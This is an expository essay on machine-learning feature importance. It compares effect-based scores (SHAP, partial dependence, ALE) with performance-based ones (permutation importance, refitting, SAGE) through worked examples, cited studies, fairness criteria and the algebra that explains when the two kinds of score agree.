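The most common effect-based score in machine learning, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), starts from individual predictions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. The value of a set S is the prediction for this case after averaging out the features outside S, as SAGE does. The most widely used version also takes the shortcut of drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones, called marginal replacement.

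For a linear model the result is simple. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, give the contribution of a feature with weight β as

β · (value in this case) − β · (average value)

In the worked example, the model predicts 3 for the case x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, and the average prediction is 0. SHAP assigns 2 to x1, 1 to x2 and 0 to x3, which adds up to 3.

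These contributions can be positive or negative, and over the whole population they average zero for each feature in this model, so analysts average their absolute values to get a global score. If a feature follows a normal distribution, its average distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The mean absolute SHAP values are therefore 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 for x1, 0.80 for x2 and 1.20 for x3. The order is the same as for the Sobol indices, but the ratios are smaller. The score for x1 is twice that for x2 here and four times as large with the Sobol indices, because variance squares the movements.

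One advantage of mean absolute SHAP is that it has the same unit as the prediction. In a model of bicycle rentals, a score of 300 for temperature would mean that temperature moves the predicted count up or down by an average of 300 bicycles.

All these contributions are relative to a reference, and a different reference can change the ranking. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, the outcome is a sum that includes X1 and X2 with equal weight, but X1 averages 0 and X2 averages 2. If the model fits perfectly, a method that measures contributions from the average gives both features a mean absolute contribution of about 0.80. A method that measures from zero gives X2 about 2.02, because it also counts X2's average of 2.

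Chen and colleagues show the same thing with a neural network that uses US health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his predicted risk depended mostly on his age and sex. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The order of the remaining features also changed when they explained the predictions for many older men at once. An epidemiologist would probably find the comparison with other older men more useful, but an insurer pricing policies for the whole population might not.

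### Scores from effect curves

Another approach is to plot how the prediction changes with a feature and measure how far the curve is from flat. The usual curve is the partial dependence plot. To draw it for x1, an analyst sets x1 to the same value in every row, runs the model and averages the predictions, then repeats the process for other values. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, score a numerical feature by the standard deviation of the curve's heights. For a categorical feature, they use the range divided by four, a rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses the variance, which ranks numerical features in the same order.

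In the worked example, the curve for x1 is the line 2·x1, so its standard deviation is 2. The scores for x2 and x3 are 1 and 1.5. With independent features, the variance of a partial dependence curve is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index.

Greenwell and colleagues computed the score for several kinds of model. In a boosted-tree model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, overall quality, neighbourhood and living area were the top three features by both the score and the trees' built-in measure. The score also works for models that have no built-in measure. For a combination of dozens of models that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section in decibels, they got 5.5 for the frequency, 3.3 for a measure of the air layer along the surface, and between 0.5 and 1.4 for the other three features.

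They also trained a neural network on simulated data with ten features, only five of which affect the outcome. Their score ranked those five highest, while two older methods based on the network's connection weights each ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fitted network can respond to an irrelevant feature, and an effect-based score for that feature should then be high. The test would have been more convincing if they had also measured how far each feature moved the network's output.

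Accumulated local effects (ALE) are a different way to draw the curve. The analyst cuts the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each case in an interval, she subtracts the prediction with the feature at the lower edge from the prediction with it at the upper edge, keeping the case's other features unchanged. She averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. Each prediction therefore uses a feature value close to the case's actual value. *Comparing Feature Ranking Methods*, a notebook for the Python library scikit-explain, ranks features by the standard deviation of this curve "instead of measuring performance loss".

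Both curves are averages, and averaging can hide an effect completely. Suppose the model is f = x1·x2, with the same independent features, so the output depends on both. At x1 = 2 the predictions are 2·x2, which average 0. They average 0 at every other value of x1 too, so the partial dependence curve is flat. The ALE curve is also flat, because a small increase in x1 changes each prediction by that increase times x2, and these changes average 0.

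| Score | x1 in the worked example | x2 | x3 | Either feature in f = x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 55% | 14% | 31% | 0% |
| Total Sobol index | 55% | 14% | 31% | 100% |
| Shapley effect, as a share | 55% | 14% | 31% | 50% |
| Mean absolute SHAP (normal features) | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of partial dependence | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of ALE | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

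SHAP detects the interaction because it also includes what x1 adds once x2 is known. It assigns each feature half of the product x1·x2 in every case, and the absolute values do not cancel.

Exact cancellation is rare in practice. In the simulated data with ten features, two of the relevant features interact, but each also has an average effect, so the curve-based score found both. Greenwell and colleagues warn that partial dependence can mislead when interactions are strong, and they propose an additional check that scores the curve for x1 while x2 is held at each of several values. For f = x1·x2, the score is 2 when x2 = 2 and 0 when x2 = 0, and this variation reveals the interaction. On a boosted-tree model of the simulated data, the check singled out the one pair that interacts, while Friedman's better-known H-statistic was highest for pairs of irrelevant features. The check has to cover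 all 45 pairs of the ten features, while the total Sobol index needs no such search.

### Mean absolute SHAP as a rule of thumb

Critics object that mean absolute SHAP is only a convenient summary of local explanations. The Shapley value's properties guarantee that the contributions to one prediction add up correctly, but they don't guarantee anything about an average of absolute values. Many scientists still use this average to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a small average does not mean the model can do without a feature. It gives an example of a model on ring-shaped data where one feature's SHAP value is zero for every case, although the predictions clearly depend on that feature.

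A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally common cases, with (x1, x2) equal to (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model is

f = x1 · (4·x2² − 1)

The predictions are −1, 1, 0 and 0. The first two cases have the same x2, so only x1 can account for the difference between them. Now compute the SHAP value of x1 for the case (1, 0):

1. If x1 comes first, the average prediction starts at 0. With x1 fixed at 1, half of the values drawn for x2 are 0 and give −1, and the other half are 1 or −1 and give 3. The average rises to 1, so x1 gets +1.
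2. If x1 comes second, x2 is already fixed at 0 and the average prediction is still 0. Fixing x1 at 1 lowers it to −1, so x1 gets −1.

The average is zero. The same cancellation happens for (−1, 0). In the other two cases, x1 is 0 and gets no credit either way. The problem comes from combinations such as (1, 1), which SHAP feeds to the model although they never occur in the data.

The remedy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose is to shuffle every column independently before computing the SHAP values, so that these combinations become cases too. In the four-case example this raises the expected score of x1 from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all combinations of this kind, the model's output does not depend on it. For small scores they prove a bound. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the score on the shuffled data is at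 most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than

d² · ε

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error.

This answers the objection, but the bound is loose. The constant 0.5 is within a mean squared difference of 0.25 of any function with values between 0 and 1, so with ten features the bound adds no information unless the score is below 0.0025. Another limitation is that the bound applies to the shuffled cases, which can differ a lot from the real ones if the features are correlated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the existing habit of using SHAP to discard features safer. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this purpose.

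A critic can also object that the choice of the absolute value is arbitrary. Suppose one feature adds 10 to the prediction in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, while another adds or subtracts 0.5 in every case. Their mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.20 and 0.50, but they contribute variances of 0.99 and 0.25, so the ranking reverses. A defender can reply that the choice depends on whether rare large movements matter more than frequent small ones. If they do, the analyst can average the squared SHAP values instead. For a model with independent features and no interactions, these averages are exactly the numerators of the Sobol indices. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) give a more general link between the Shapley value of a single change in the prediction and the division of the overall variance.

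### Dependence on the output scale

A model that predicts whether something will happen can report its output in several ways. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts them to a probability p. A bank may then convert the probability to a decision to accept or reject. A feature's effect-based score can depend on which of these outputs is used.

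Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases with two independent, normally distributed features. They measured each feature's strength as its weight times its standard deviation, and compared mean absolute SHAP on the three scales:

| Strengths of the two features | Ratio of scores, log-odds | Probability | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|---|
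| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |

Here the average log-odds are 0. In the last row, the scores for log-odds and probability agree because the log-odds hardly vary, and the curve that converts them to probabilities is almost straight over a short range. Individual explanations can differ more seriously between the two scales. With strengths of 2 and 1 and average log-odds of 1, a feature's contribution had opposite signs on the two scales in 10.71% of cases, and the most important feature differed in 5.53%.

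The stronger feature stayed ahead in all these simulations, but the order of the global scores can also reverse between the log-odds and probability scales. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are very safe, and a feature x1 determines whether their log-odds of repayment are 4 or 8. The other half are borderline, and x2 determines whether their log-odds are −0.5 or 0.5. On the log-odds scale, x1 moves the output by 4 and x2 moves it by 1. On the probability scale, x1 moves the output by less than 2 percentage points, from 98.2% to almost 100%, while x2 moves it by 24 points, from 38% to 62%. If the bank lends whenever the probability is above 50%, x2 determines whether each borderline applicant gets a loan, while x1 has no effect on any decision.

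Kumar and Chandran reply that the scale should depend on how the model is used. The bank should explain the decision if it uses the model to accept or reject applications, and the probability if it uses the model to estimate how many loans will default. Defenders of performance-based importance give a similar reply about choosing a metric, and both replies have the same weakness, because analysts often use whichever scale or metric their software reports. Performance-based scores can avoid the choice of scale, though. The AUC depends only on how the model orders the cases, so shuffling a feature lowers it by the same amount on the log-odds and probability scales.

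The reply also means that a bank gets two rankings if it uses one model both to decide on applications and to set aside money for defaults. Kumar and Chandran accept this and conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. Two rankings are reasonable for someone who wants to know what drives the model's behaviour, if the bank acts on two different outputs. The applicant near the threshold needs the explanation of the decision, and the manager who sets aside the money needs the explanation of the probability.

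## The case for choosing by the question asked

When challenged, defenders of both kinds of score tell analysts to consider how people will use the model. A third group of researchers starts from that advice and argues that a ranking by lost performance and a ranking by change in predictions can both be correct, because they answer different questions. Raskutti and colleagues call these "different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single underlying quantity".

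### Three questions about a feature

The lecture slides from SLDS LMU list three things an analyst may want to know:

1. Does changing the feature change the model's prediction?
2. Does the feature carry information about the true outcome?
3. Does the model need the feature, given all the others, to predict as well as it does?

The example in the slides is a model of COVID risk with five features: contacts, trust, vaccination, a test result and a column of noise. The model uses the noise column, so changing the noise changes the prediction, even though the noise is unrelated to risk. A model that fits poorly may not use contacts, even though they carry information about risk. Trust and vaccination are correlated and both carry information about risk, but only vaccination is directly connected to it. A good model that has the vaccination data gains nothing from trust.

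"Which features matter?" therefore has three correct answers here, depending on what "matter" means. If it means changing the model's prediction, noise matters and contacts may not. If it means carrying information about the label, contacts and trust matter but noise does not. If it means adding information beyond all the other features, neither noise nor trust matters. A feature can also be necessary without carrying any information by itself. For example, when the label is whether two fair coins differ, neither coin alone helps predict it, but both are needed to determine it.

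The slides' criterion for the last question is whether the feature and the outcome are independent given the other features. That is a fact about the data, although the question's wording suggests that it is about the fitted model. A fitted model can rely heavily on a feature that a better model would not need. In the slides' example, a random forest uses x2 because it never split on x1, although x1 contains all the useful information in x2. Shuffling x2 would make that forest much less accurate, but a forest retrained without x2 could use x1 and do just as well. Permutation importance therefore measures something that is not on the list of questions, which is how much this particular model's accuracy depends on the feature.

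### What a score of zero means

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that some effect is absent. Raskutti and colleagues similarly define several ways a feature can be irrelevant, which they call "null importance", and classify methods by the kind of irrelevance a score of zero should indicate.

| Kind of irrelevance | Feature j is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing feature j alone never changes f(x) |
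| Marginal statistical | I(X_j; Y) = 0 |
| Conditional statistical | I(X_j; Y, given all other features) = 0 |
| Risk-based | R*₋j − R* = 0 |
| Causal | the distribution of Y under do(X_j = x) is the same for every x |

Here I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. R* is the lowest expected loss any model in a chosen class can achieve with all the features, and R*₋j is the lowest without feature j. do(X_j = x) means that someone sets the feature to x, as in an experiment, instead of observing that value.

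A feature can also be functionally irrelevant only locally. The function max(0, x1) depends on x1 overall, but it is constant around x1 = −1, so x1 is irrelevant there. Saliency maps score features by the slope of the model's output at a single case, so they can give a score of zero to a locally relevant feature. The slope of x1² is zero at x1 = 0, although any change in x1 from there changes the output.

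Effect-based scores correspond to functional irrelevance. Performance-based scores correspond less closely to the risk-based definition, which concerns the best achievable model. Refitting estimates R*₋j − R* if the algorithm finds the best model both times. Permutation importance does not estimate this difference. Raskutti and colleagues mention permutation importance when they introduce the risk-based notion, group it with the functional methods in their experiments, and leave it out of their table of theoretical guarantees.

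A performance-based score is hard to match to a single question because it can be zero for two reasons. The model may ignore the feature, even if a better model would find it useful. The model may also use a feature that is only noise, such as x3 in the worked example, which has a weight of 1.5. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but measuring how far the predictions move would.

### When the kinds of irrelevance coincide

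An analyst can use a score designed for one question to answer another if the same features are irrelevant to both questions. Raskutti and colleagues prove several results about when this holds and give counterexamples where the conditions fail.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the label is exactly f(X), f is smooth enough, and the feature still varies freely when the other features are fixed. This still holds if independent noise is added to the label, but f must be the function that generates the labels, so the two aren't guaranteed to coincide for a fitted model that differs from that function. They can also differ when the feature doesn't vary freely. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the label equals both. The model f = ½·x1 + ½·x2 predicts perfectly, and x1 adds no information once x2 is known. But f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1, so the output depends on x1.

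Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models includes the true distribution of the label given the features, and only that distribution minimises the loss. Log loss meets the second requirement. Squared error does not, because any distribution with the correct mean minimises it. For example, roadworks might make a journey time less predictable without changing its average. Knowing about the roadworks would not reduce squared error, but it would help someone decide when to leave to catch a train.

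A model class that is too narrow can cause the opposite mistake. Let x1 be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let x2 and the label both equal x1². Given x1, x2 adds no information about the label. But removing x2 from a linear model raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4/45, or about 0.09, because the best linear model using only x1 always predicts 1/3.

Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial, and every value of interest can occur. Outside experiments, an unmeasured common cause can make a feature informative even though changing it would have no effect. A feature can also have an effect but add no information if the model includes the intermediate step through which it acts. For example, a drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the patient's blood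 pressure after treatment.

If a feature is independent of the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The two coins show that the converse fails, since each coin alone is uninformative but together they determine the outcome. Another example in the paper is meant to show this too, but it doesn't work because it sets the label equal to x1, so a second feature can add nothing.

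A positive score from a Shapley-based method such as SAGE does not show that a model needs the feature, because these scores average over many sets of features. Suppose X has variance 1, M equals X plus independent noise of variance 1, and the label equals M. The best achievable squared error is 2 with no features, 1 with X alone and 0 with M. Refitting without X does not increase the error, so X is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. But X reduces the error by 1 if it is added before M and by 0 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. A recent variant called MinShap takes the smallest contribution instead of the average, which correctly gives X a score of 0. It also gives each of the two coins 0, because one coin contributes nothing without the other.

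### Simulations and tumour data

To see how much these distinctions matter in practice, Raskutti and colleagues simulated data from ten mechanisms, each with 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. They generated datasets of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. For each method, they calculated how much of the total importance went to features that are irrelevant under each definition. These are some of the results for 500 cases:

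| Mechanism | Status of the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of near-copies, both in the formula | The copies are functionally relevant but irrelevant in the risk-based sense | Shuffling gave the copies high scores; refitting gave little to either member of a pair |
| Chains where only the last feature affects the label directly | Earlier features are causally relevant but irrelevant in the risk-based sense | SAGE credited the earlier features; MinShap did not |
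| Products of two features | All are relevant under every definition | Refitting missed them because the new models did not learn the products; MinShap gave them zero |

Shuffling did well on the near-copies by the functional definition and badly by the risk-based one, although its scores were the same. Refitting failed for a different reason in the last row. It measured the right quantity, but estimation error made the result inaccurate.

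In the simulations, most methods that examine a prediction function received the true formula instead of a fitted model. This is reasonable for comparing definitions, but it limits what the simulations can show, because the true formula never uses noise features, on which performance-based and effect-based scores differ most.

The design also makes some methods look better than they are. Scores from partial dependence curves did well on the products, although these curves should be flat there, as they were for f = x1·x2. This is probably because chance tilts the relevant features' curves slightly in a finite sample, while the noise features' curves stay exactly flat because the formula does not contain those features. The relevant features then receive all the importance, however small it is. With a fitted model, the noise features' curves would tilt slightly too.

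The researchers also applied twelve methods to 461 tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. A random forest used 300 molecular features to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.770. The protein beta-catenin scored high on integrated gradients, an effect-based method that adds up slopes of the output between a reference case and the actual one. The predicted probability changes sharply with this protein. But knockoffs, which test a feature against an artificial copy with no additional information about the label, did not detect that beta-catenin added anything to the other features.

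One microRNA showed the reverse pattern. The forest's average prediction hardly changed as it varied, yet it scored high on knockoffs and on the lasso, a linear model that drops weak features. Some of this disagreement may come from using different models rather than asking different questions, because the lasso coefficients describe a separate model from the forest.

### Fairness criteria as kinds of irrelevance

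Raskutti and colleagues use the same scheme to sort definitions of fairness. Each definition requires a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to be irrelevant in some sense:

| Criterion | Requirement | Kind of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions are independent of the attribute | Marginal statistical |
| Equalised odds | Predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome | Conditional statistical |
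| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people with a positive true outcome | Conditional statistical |
| Proxy fairness | A given feature has no information about the attribute that the other features lack | Conditional statistical, with the attribute as the label |
| Individual fairness | Changing the attribute does not change the prediction for a given case | Local functional |
| Counterfactual fairness | Intervening on the attribute does not change the distribution of predictions | Causal |

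Individual fairness fits only loosely. Its original definition requires similar people to receive similar predictions, which the paper translates into a zero slope with respect to the protected attribute. A yes-or-no attribute has no slope, so in practice an auditor would compare the predictions for its two values.

None of the criteria in the table is risk-based. They don't depend on whether the attribute makes the predictions more accurate, so a performance-based score for the attribute cannot show that a model meets any of them.

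### Matching scores to tasks

An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses applicants' sex should therefore measure how much its predictions move. In the earlier bank example, shuffling a noise feature left the expected error unchanged but reversed about 26% of decisions. Being female may raise some applicants' predictions and lower others', so the auditor also needs a score in which opposite changes do not cancel, such as the mean squared movement.

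But an effect-based score for the attribute does not reveal proxies. Suppose a model does not use ethnic group as an input and approves all applicants from the north of a city and no others. If 90% of one group and 10% of another live there, those are also the groups' approval rates, yet changing an applicant's recorded group would not change the prediction. The auditor has to compare predictions between the groups to find the disparity.

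Deciding whether to pay for a measurement requires refitting the model without it. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor whose model predicts a disease from several biomarkers, and who wants to know whether measuring one of them is strictly necessary for the best predictions. If the clinic stopped measuring it, it would train a new model without it, so the new model's loss is the one that matters. Shuffling the biomarker's values shows how the old model performs when it receives wrong values. In the worked example, shuffling x1 raised the squared error by 4, while refitting the best linear model without x1 would raise it by only 1. If the clinic bought its model and cannot retrain it, it should instead measure the loss when a typical value replaces the missing measurement.

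If the clinic plans to drop several measurements, it also has to test removing them together. When two blood tests provide the same information, dropping either one doesn't make predictions worse, but dropping both may make them much worse. *Disentangled Feature Importance* accepts that refitting correctly treats shared information as redundant when selecting features. It argues against using the same scores to credit features for their predictive signal, because a feature with a strong signal can then get a score of zero.

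Performance-based scores are also useful for finding leaks. A leak is a feature that reveals the label in the data but won't be available when the model is in use. In the bank-marketing data from the SAGE experiments, the length of the phone call is a leak if the bank wants to decide whom to call, because the length is unknown until the call ends. Evaluating the model on test data won't expose the leak, because the test data contain the same column. An analyst can train a model on each feature alone and look for any that predict suspiciously well. A large effect on the model's predictions is weaker evidence of a leak, because a model may respond strongly to a useless feature. Refitting the model without a feature can miss a leak if another column contains the same information. No score can distinguish a leak from a legitimate feature that predicts very well, so someone has to find out when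 each value becomes available.

### Learning about the world

Scientists often care less about the model than about the process that generated the data. Ewald and colleagues wrote their guide for this purpose, and they argue that no single score can show more than one type of association between a feature and the label. Their recommendations depend on what the scientist wants to know:

| Question | Suitable methods | Practical difficulty |
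|---|---|---|
| Is the feature informative by itself? | A model trained on that feature alone; SAGE's performance function for that feature; shuffling | Shuffling requires independence between features, which is rarely realistic; the one-feature model needs little computation |
| Does it add anything to all the others? | Refitting without it; conditional replacement; SAGE's performance function with and without it | Refitting needs a second model of the label; conditional replacement needs a model of the feature given the others |
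| Does it add anything to a chosen set? | Refitting on the set, with and without the feature; shuffling that preserves the feature's relationship to the set | The difficulty depends on the size of the set |

Conditional replacement fills in values that are plausible given the case's other features. The guide does not say which of the three methods is best in practice for the question about all the other features. It adds that scientists can test for independence directly, without an importance score, and that this seems particularly suitable for a feature considered by itself.

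A positive score is generally better evidence than a zero. If the replacement values have the right distribution, a non-zero score from conditional replacement implies that the feature adds information, even if the model is poor. A zero implies that the feature adds nothing only if the model is the best possible one under log loss. With refitting, even a positive score is conclusive only if both models are the best possible for their features. Ewald and colleagues admit that it is almost impossible to be sure a model is the best possible, so in practice these rules can only guide interpretation.

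In the bicycle-rental data, for example, their random forest had an R² of 0.90 on test data, but shuffling and refitting ranked the features differently. They explain that shuffling can give high scores to features that only share information with useful ones, while refitting gives them to features that add information the others lack. They also recommend using test data, reporting the uncertainty of the scores, and correcting for multiple comparisons when testing many features.

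None of these methods is enough to answer a causal question. The doctor may also want to treat the disease, but treating a symptom that predicts the disease does not cure it. Burk and colleagues likewise warn that their software's scores measure predictive importance and do not imply a causal effect.

Even with experimental data, the question has to be specific. Raskutti and colleagues discuss models that predict how cells respond when researchers switch off particular genes. Switching off any of these genes causes some of the same changes in a cell, so a model can appear successful after learning only those shared changes. Its predictions then depend on whether a gene was switched off, but not on which one.

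### Objections to choosing by question

Not everyone accepts that all these questions are about importance. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes that any importance measure should, at minimum, count a feature as important only if it provides unique predictive information. Effect-based scores fail this requirement whenever a model uses noise. The paper cites a consensus in the literature as support, but the three works it cites, including the guide by Ewald and colleagues, all study predictive performance. The requirement is a sensible definition for that purpose, but it gives an auditor no reason to ignore a protected attribute that changes decisions without improving them.

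A more practical objection is that choosing a method by the question asked does not help people who have no precise question. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Almost all agreed that the numerical values from different methods are not comparable, but most still counted it as a disagreement when the methods named different top features. We should expect the top features to differ if the methods answer different questions.

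In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations of a model trained on COMPAS data and said which they would rely on, with "it depends" as an option. The most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%) and agreement with intuition (32%). Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% described no way of resolving the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. One participant wrote, "I hope research community can provide some guidance".

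The samples were small, and the explanations all concerned single predictions and came from methods that track the model's output, such as SHAP. The study therefore shows how people handle conflicts between effect-based methods. They seem unlikely to be more systematic when an effect-based score conflicts with a performance-based one, but Krishna and colleagues did not test this.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found similar habits. The main reasons for choosing an explanation method were ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Yet respondents had goals in mind, with 58.8% wanting to find patterns in their data, 58.8% wanting to increase trust and 52.9% wanting to debug a model. Finding patterns in data favours performance-based scores from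 a good model, and debugging favours scores for the model being debugged. Increasing trust does not favour any particular score. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation is for before developing more methods.

Asking users what they need may not be enough. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of a clinical system, notes that decades of software-engineering research have found users "often unable to articulate their needs". It recommends observing people at work as well as interviewing them. An analyst can do something similar on a small scale by asking what would happen if a feature turned out to be unimportant. If a hospital manager replies that the hospital would stop paying for the test that produces the feature, the analyst should refit the model without that feature.

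The analyst should decide which question to ask before computing any scores. Otherwise, someone who dislikes one ranking can choose a question that justifies another. For example, a lender whose model relies on applicants' age could find that age has a permutation importance close to zero, report only that score, and claim afterwards that the goal was to measure age's contribution to accuracy.

Showing users several scores together is not a reliable substitute for choosing the one that answers their question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. When an explanation did not answer a question, participants often invented an answer. Some, for example, saw a curve of how one applicant's prediction changes with a feature and took its shape as evidence of that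 feature's importance. Giving participants more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes.

The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation cannot answer their question, explains why, and offers a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study did not compare performance-based with effect-based scores, but it suggests a remedy that works even when users have not stated a question. An analyst can label a chart "how much worse the predictions get without this feature" or "how far this feature moves the predictions", and state what readers cannot conclude from it.

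## When the two scores must agree

The choice between the two scores matters only when they differ. For squared error, a few lines of algebra give the difference for any model and feature, and show when it is zero.

### Splitting the rise in loss

As before, Y is the label, f is the original prediction and f′ is the prediction after shuffling. The new error is the old error plus the shift in the prediction:

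Y − f′ = (Y − f) + (f − f′)

Squaring both sides, averaging over the population and subtracting the old squared error gives

rise in loss = E[(f − f′)²] + 2·E[(Y − f)(f − f′)]

The term E[(f − f′)²] is the movement, which is the effect-based score. The rest is the gap between the two scores, and only this part involves the labels.

In the single case from the worked example, the residual was 1. When shuffling lowered the prediction from 3 to −1, the squared movement was 16 and the gap was 2·1·4 = 8, so the squared error rose by 24. When shuffling instead raised the prediction from 3 to 4, the squared movement was 1 and the gap was 2·1·(−1) = −2, so the squared error fell by 1.

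Over the whole population the gap has a simpler form. Shuffling picks the new value without looking at the case's label, so the randomness of that value averages out. Write f̄ for the average of f′ over all the values that shuffling could supply. Then

gap = 2·E[(Y − f)(f − f̄)]

The difference f − f̄ is what the feature's actual value contributes to the prediction, compared with a typical value. The gap is positive if the residuals tend to have the same sign as this contribution, meaning the model moves its predictions in the right direction but not far enough. The gap is negative if the model moves them too far or in the wrong direction.

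The original split into movement and gap holds whether f′ comes from shuffling, conditional replacement, or a refitted model.

### Weights that are too large or too small

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and a linear model gives a feature the weight b when the true weight is β. The feature contributes b·x to the prediction and leaves (β − b)·x in the residual. The gap is therefore 2b(β − b), and

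movement = 2b²

rise in loss = 2b² + 2b(β − b) = 2βb

| Model's weight | β | b | Rise in loss | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Too large (x1 in the worked example) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Too small (x2) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Should be zero (x3) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The movement grows with the square of the model's weight b and does not depend on the true weight β. The rise is proportional to b, and its size and sign also depend on β. The last row shows the earlier model f = −x1, which performed better after shuffling.

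Dividing the rise by the movement gives β/b, the true weight divided by the model's weight. This ratio explains the reversed rankings in the worked example. It is 1/2 for x1, 3 for x2 and 0 for x3, and multiplying the movements 8, 2 and 4.5 by these ratios gives the rises 4, 6 and 0. The movement of x1 is four times that of x2, but its ratio is a sixth as large, so x2 ranks higher on lost performance.

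If the ratio between the two scores is positive and the same for every feature, the rankings agree even if the scores differ. For example, if a model gives each feature half its true weight, each feature's performance-based score is twice its effect-based score. So the rankings can reverse only if a model gets some features more wrong than others.

Refitting the best linear model without the feature raises its loss by β², which depends only on the true relationship. Half the movement is b², which depends only on the model. Half the rise in loss from shuffling is βb, so permutation importance depends on both. When b and β have the same sign, βb is the geometric mean of β² and b².

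*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) assumes that b = β and finds that permutation importance then depends only on the size of the weight and the variance of the feature. It justifies the assumption by arguing that errors in the weights increase the loss both before and after shuffling, but the two effects do not cancel. When β = 1 and b = 2, the wrong weight adds 1 to the squared error before shuffling and 3 after it, so the rise is 4 instead of 2. When b = 0.5, the wrong weight lowers the error after shuffling from 2 to 1.25.

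The two scores can disagree even when the model is calibrated. A calibrated model is right on average at every level of its predictions, so days with a predicted 300 bicycle rentals have 300 on average. Take the worked example without x3, so that the model is f = 2·x1 + x2, and let the features be normally distributed. This model is calibrated because its covariance with the label, 2·1 + 1·3 = 5, equals its variance, 4 + 1. The rises are 4 for x1 and 6 for x2, while the movements are 8 and 2. Calibration makes the totals equal, at 10 each, but the weight on x1 is too large and the weight on x2 too small, so the two scores rank the features in opposite orders.

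### When the model is the conditional mean

The conditional mean, written E[Y | X], is the average label among all cases with the same feature values. In the worked example it is x1 + 3·x2. No model has a lower expected squared error.

If f is the conditional mean, the residuals average zero among cases with the same feature values. The shift f − f′ depends only on those values and on the replacement, which is chosen by shuffling without using the label. The product of residual and shift therefore averages zero, so the gap is zero for every feature, even if the features are correlated and the labels are noisy. In the worked example, with the true weights 1, 3 and 0, the rise and the movement are both 2, 18 and 0.

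Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, state this result for a model that is "a perfect predictor" and add that both scores then equal twice the feature's total Sobol index, measured in units of variance. If "a perfect predictor" means one that predicts every label exactly, the condition is stricter than necessary, because noise around the conditional mean doesn't affect the result. One of their test problems shows this with ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1, true weights from 0 to 1.5, and noisy labels. For a model with exactly the true weights, both scores for a feature with weight β are β²/6, which is 0.375 for the feature with weight 1.5 and 0.167 for each feature with weight 1.

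For a simulator without noise, the output is the label, so the condition holds automatically. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) starts from this case and shows that defining importance by predictive potential is equivalent to using total Sobol indices. This equivalence also explains why some papers use a term from sensitivity analysis for a performance-based score, which can be confusing. For example, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* extends the name "total Sobol index" to any loss.

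The two scores can agree and still both miss a feature's effect. In the earlier example, the roadworks changed the spread of a journey time but not its average, so the conditional mean does not depend on them and both scores are zero.

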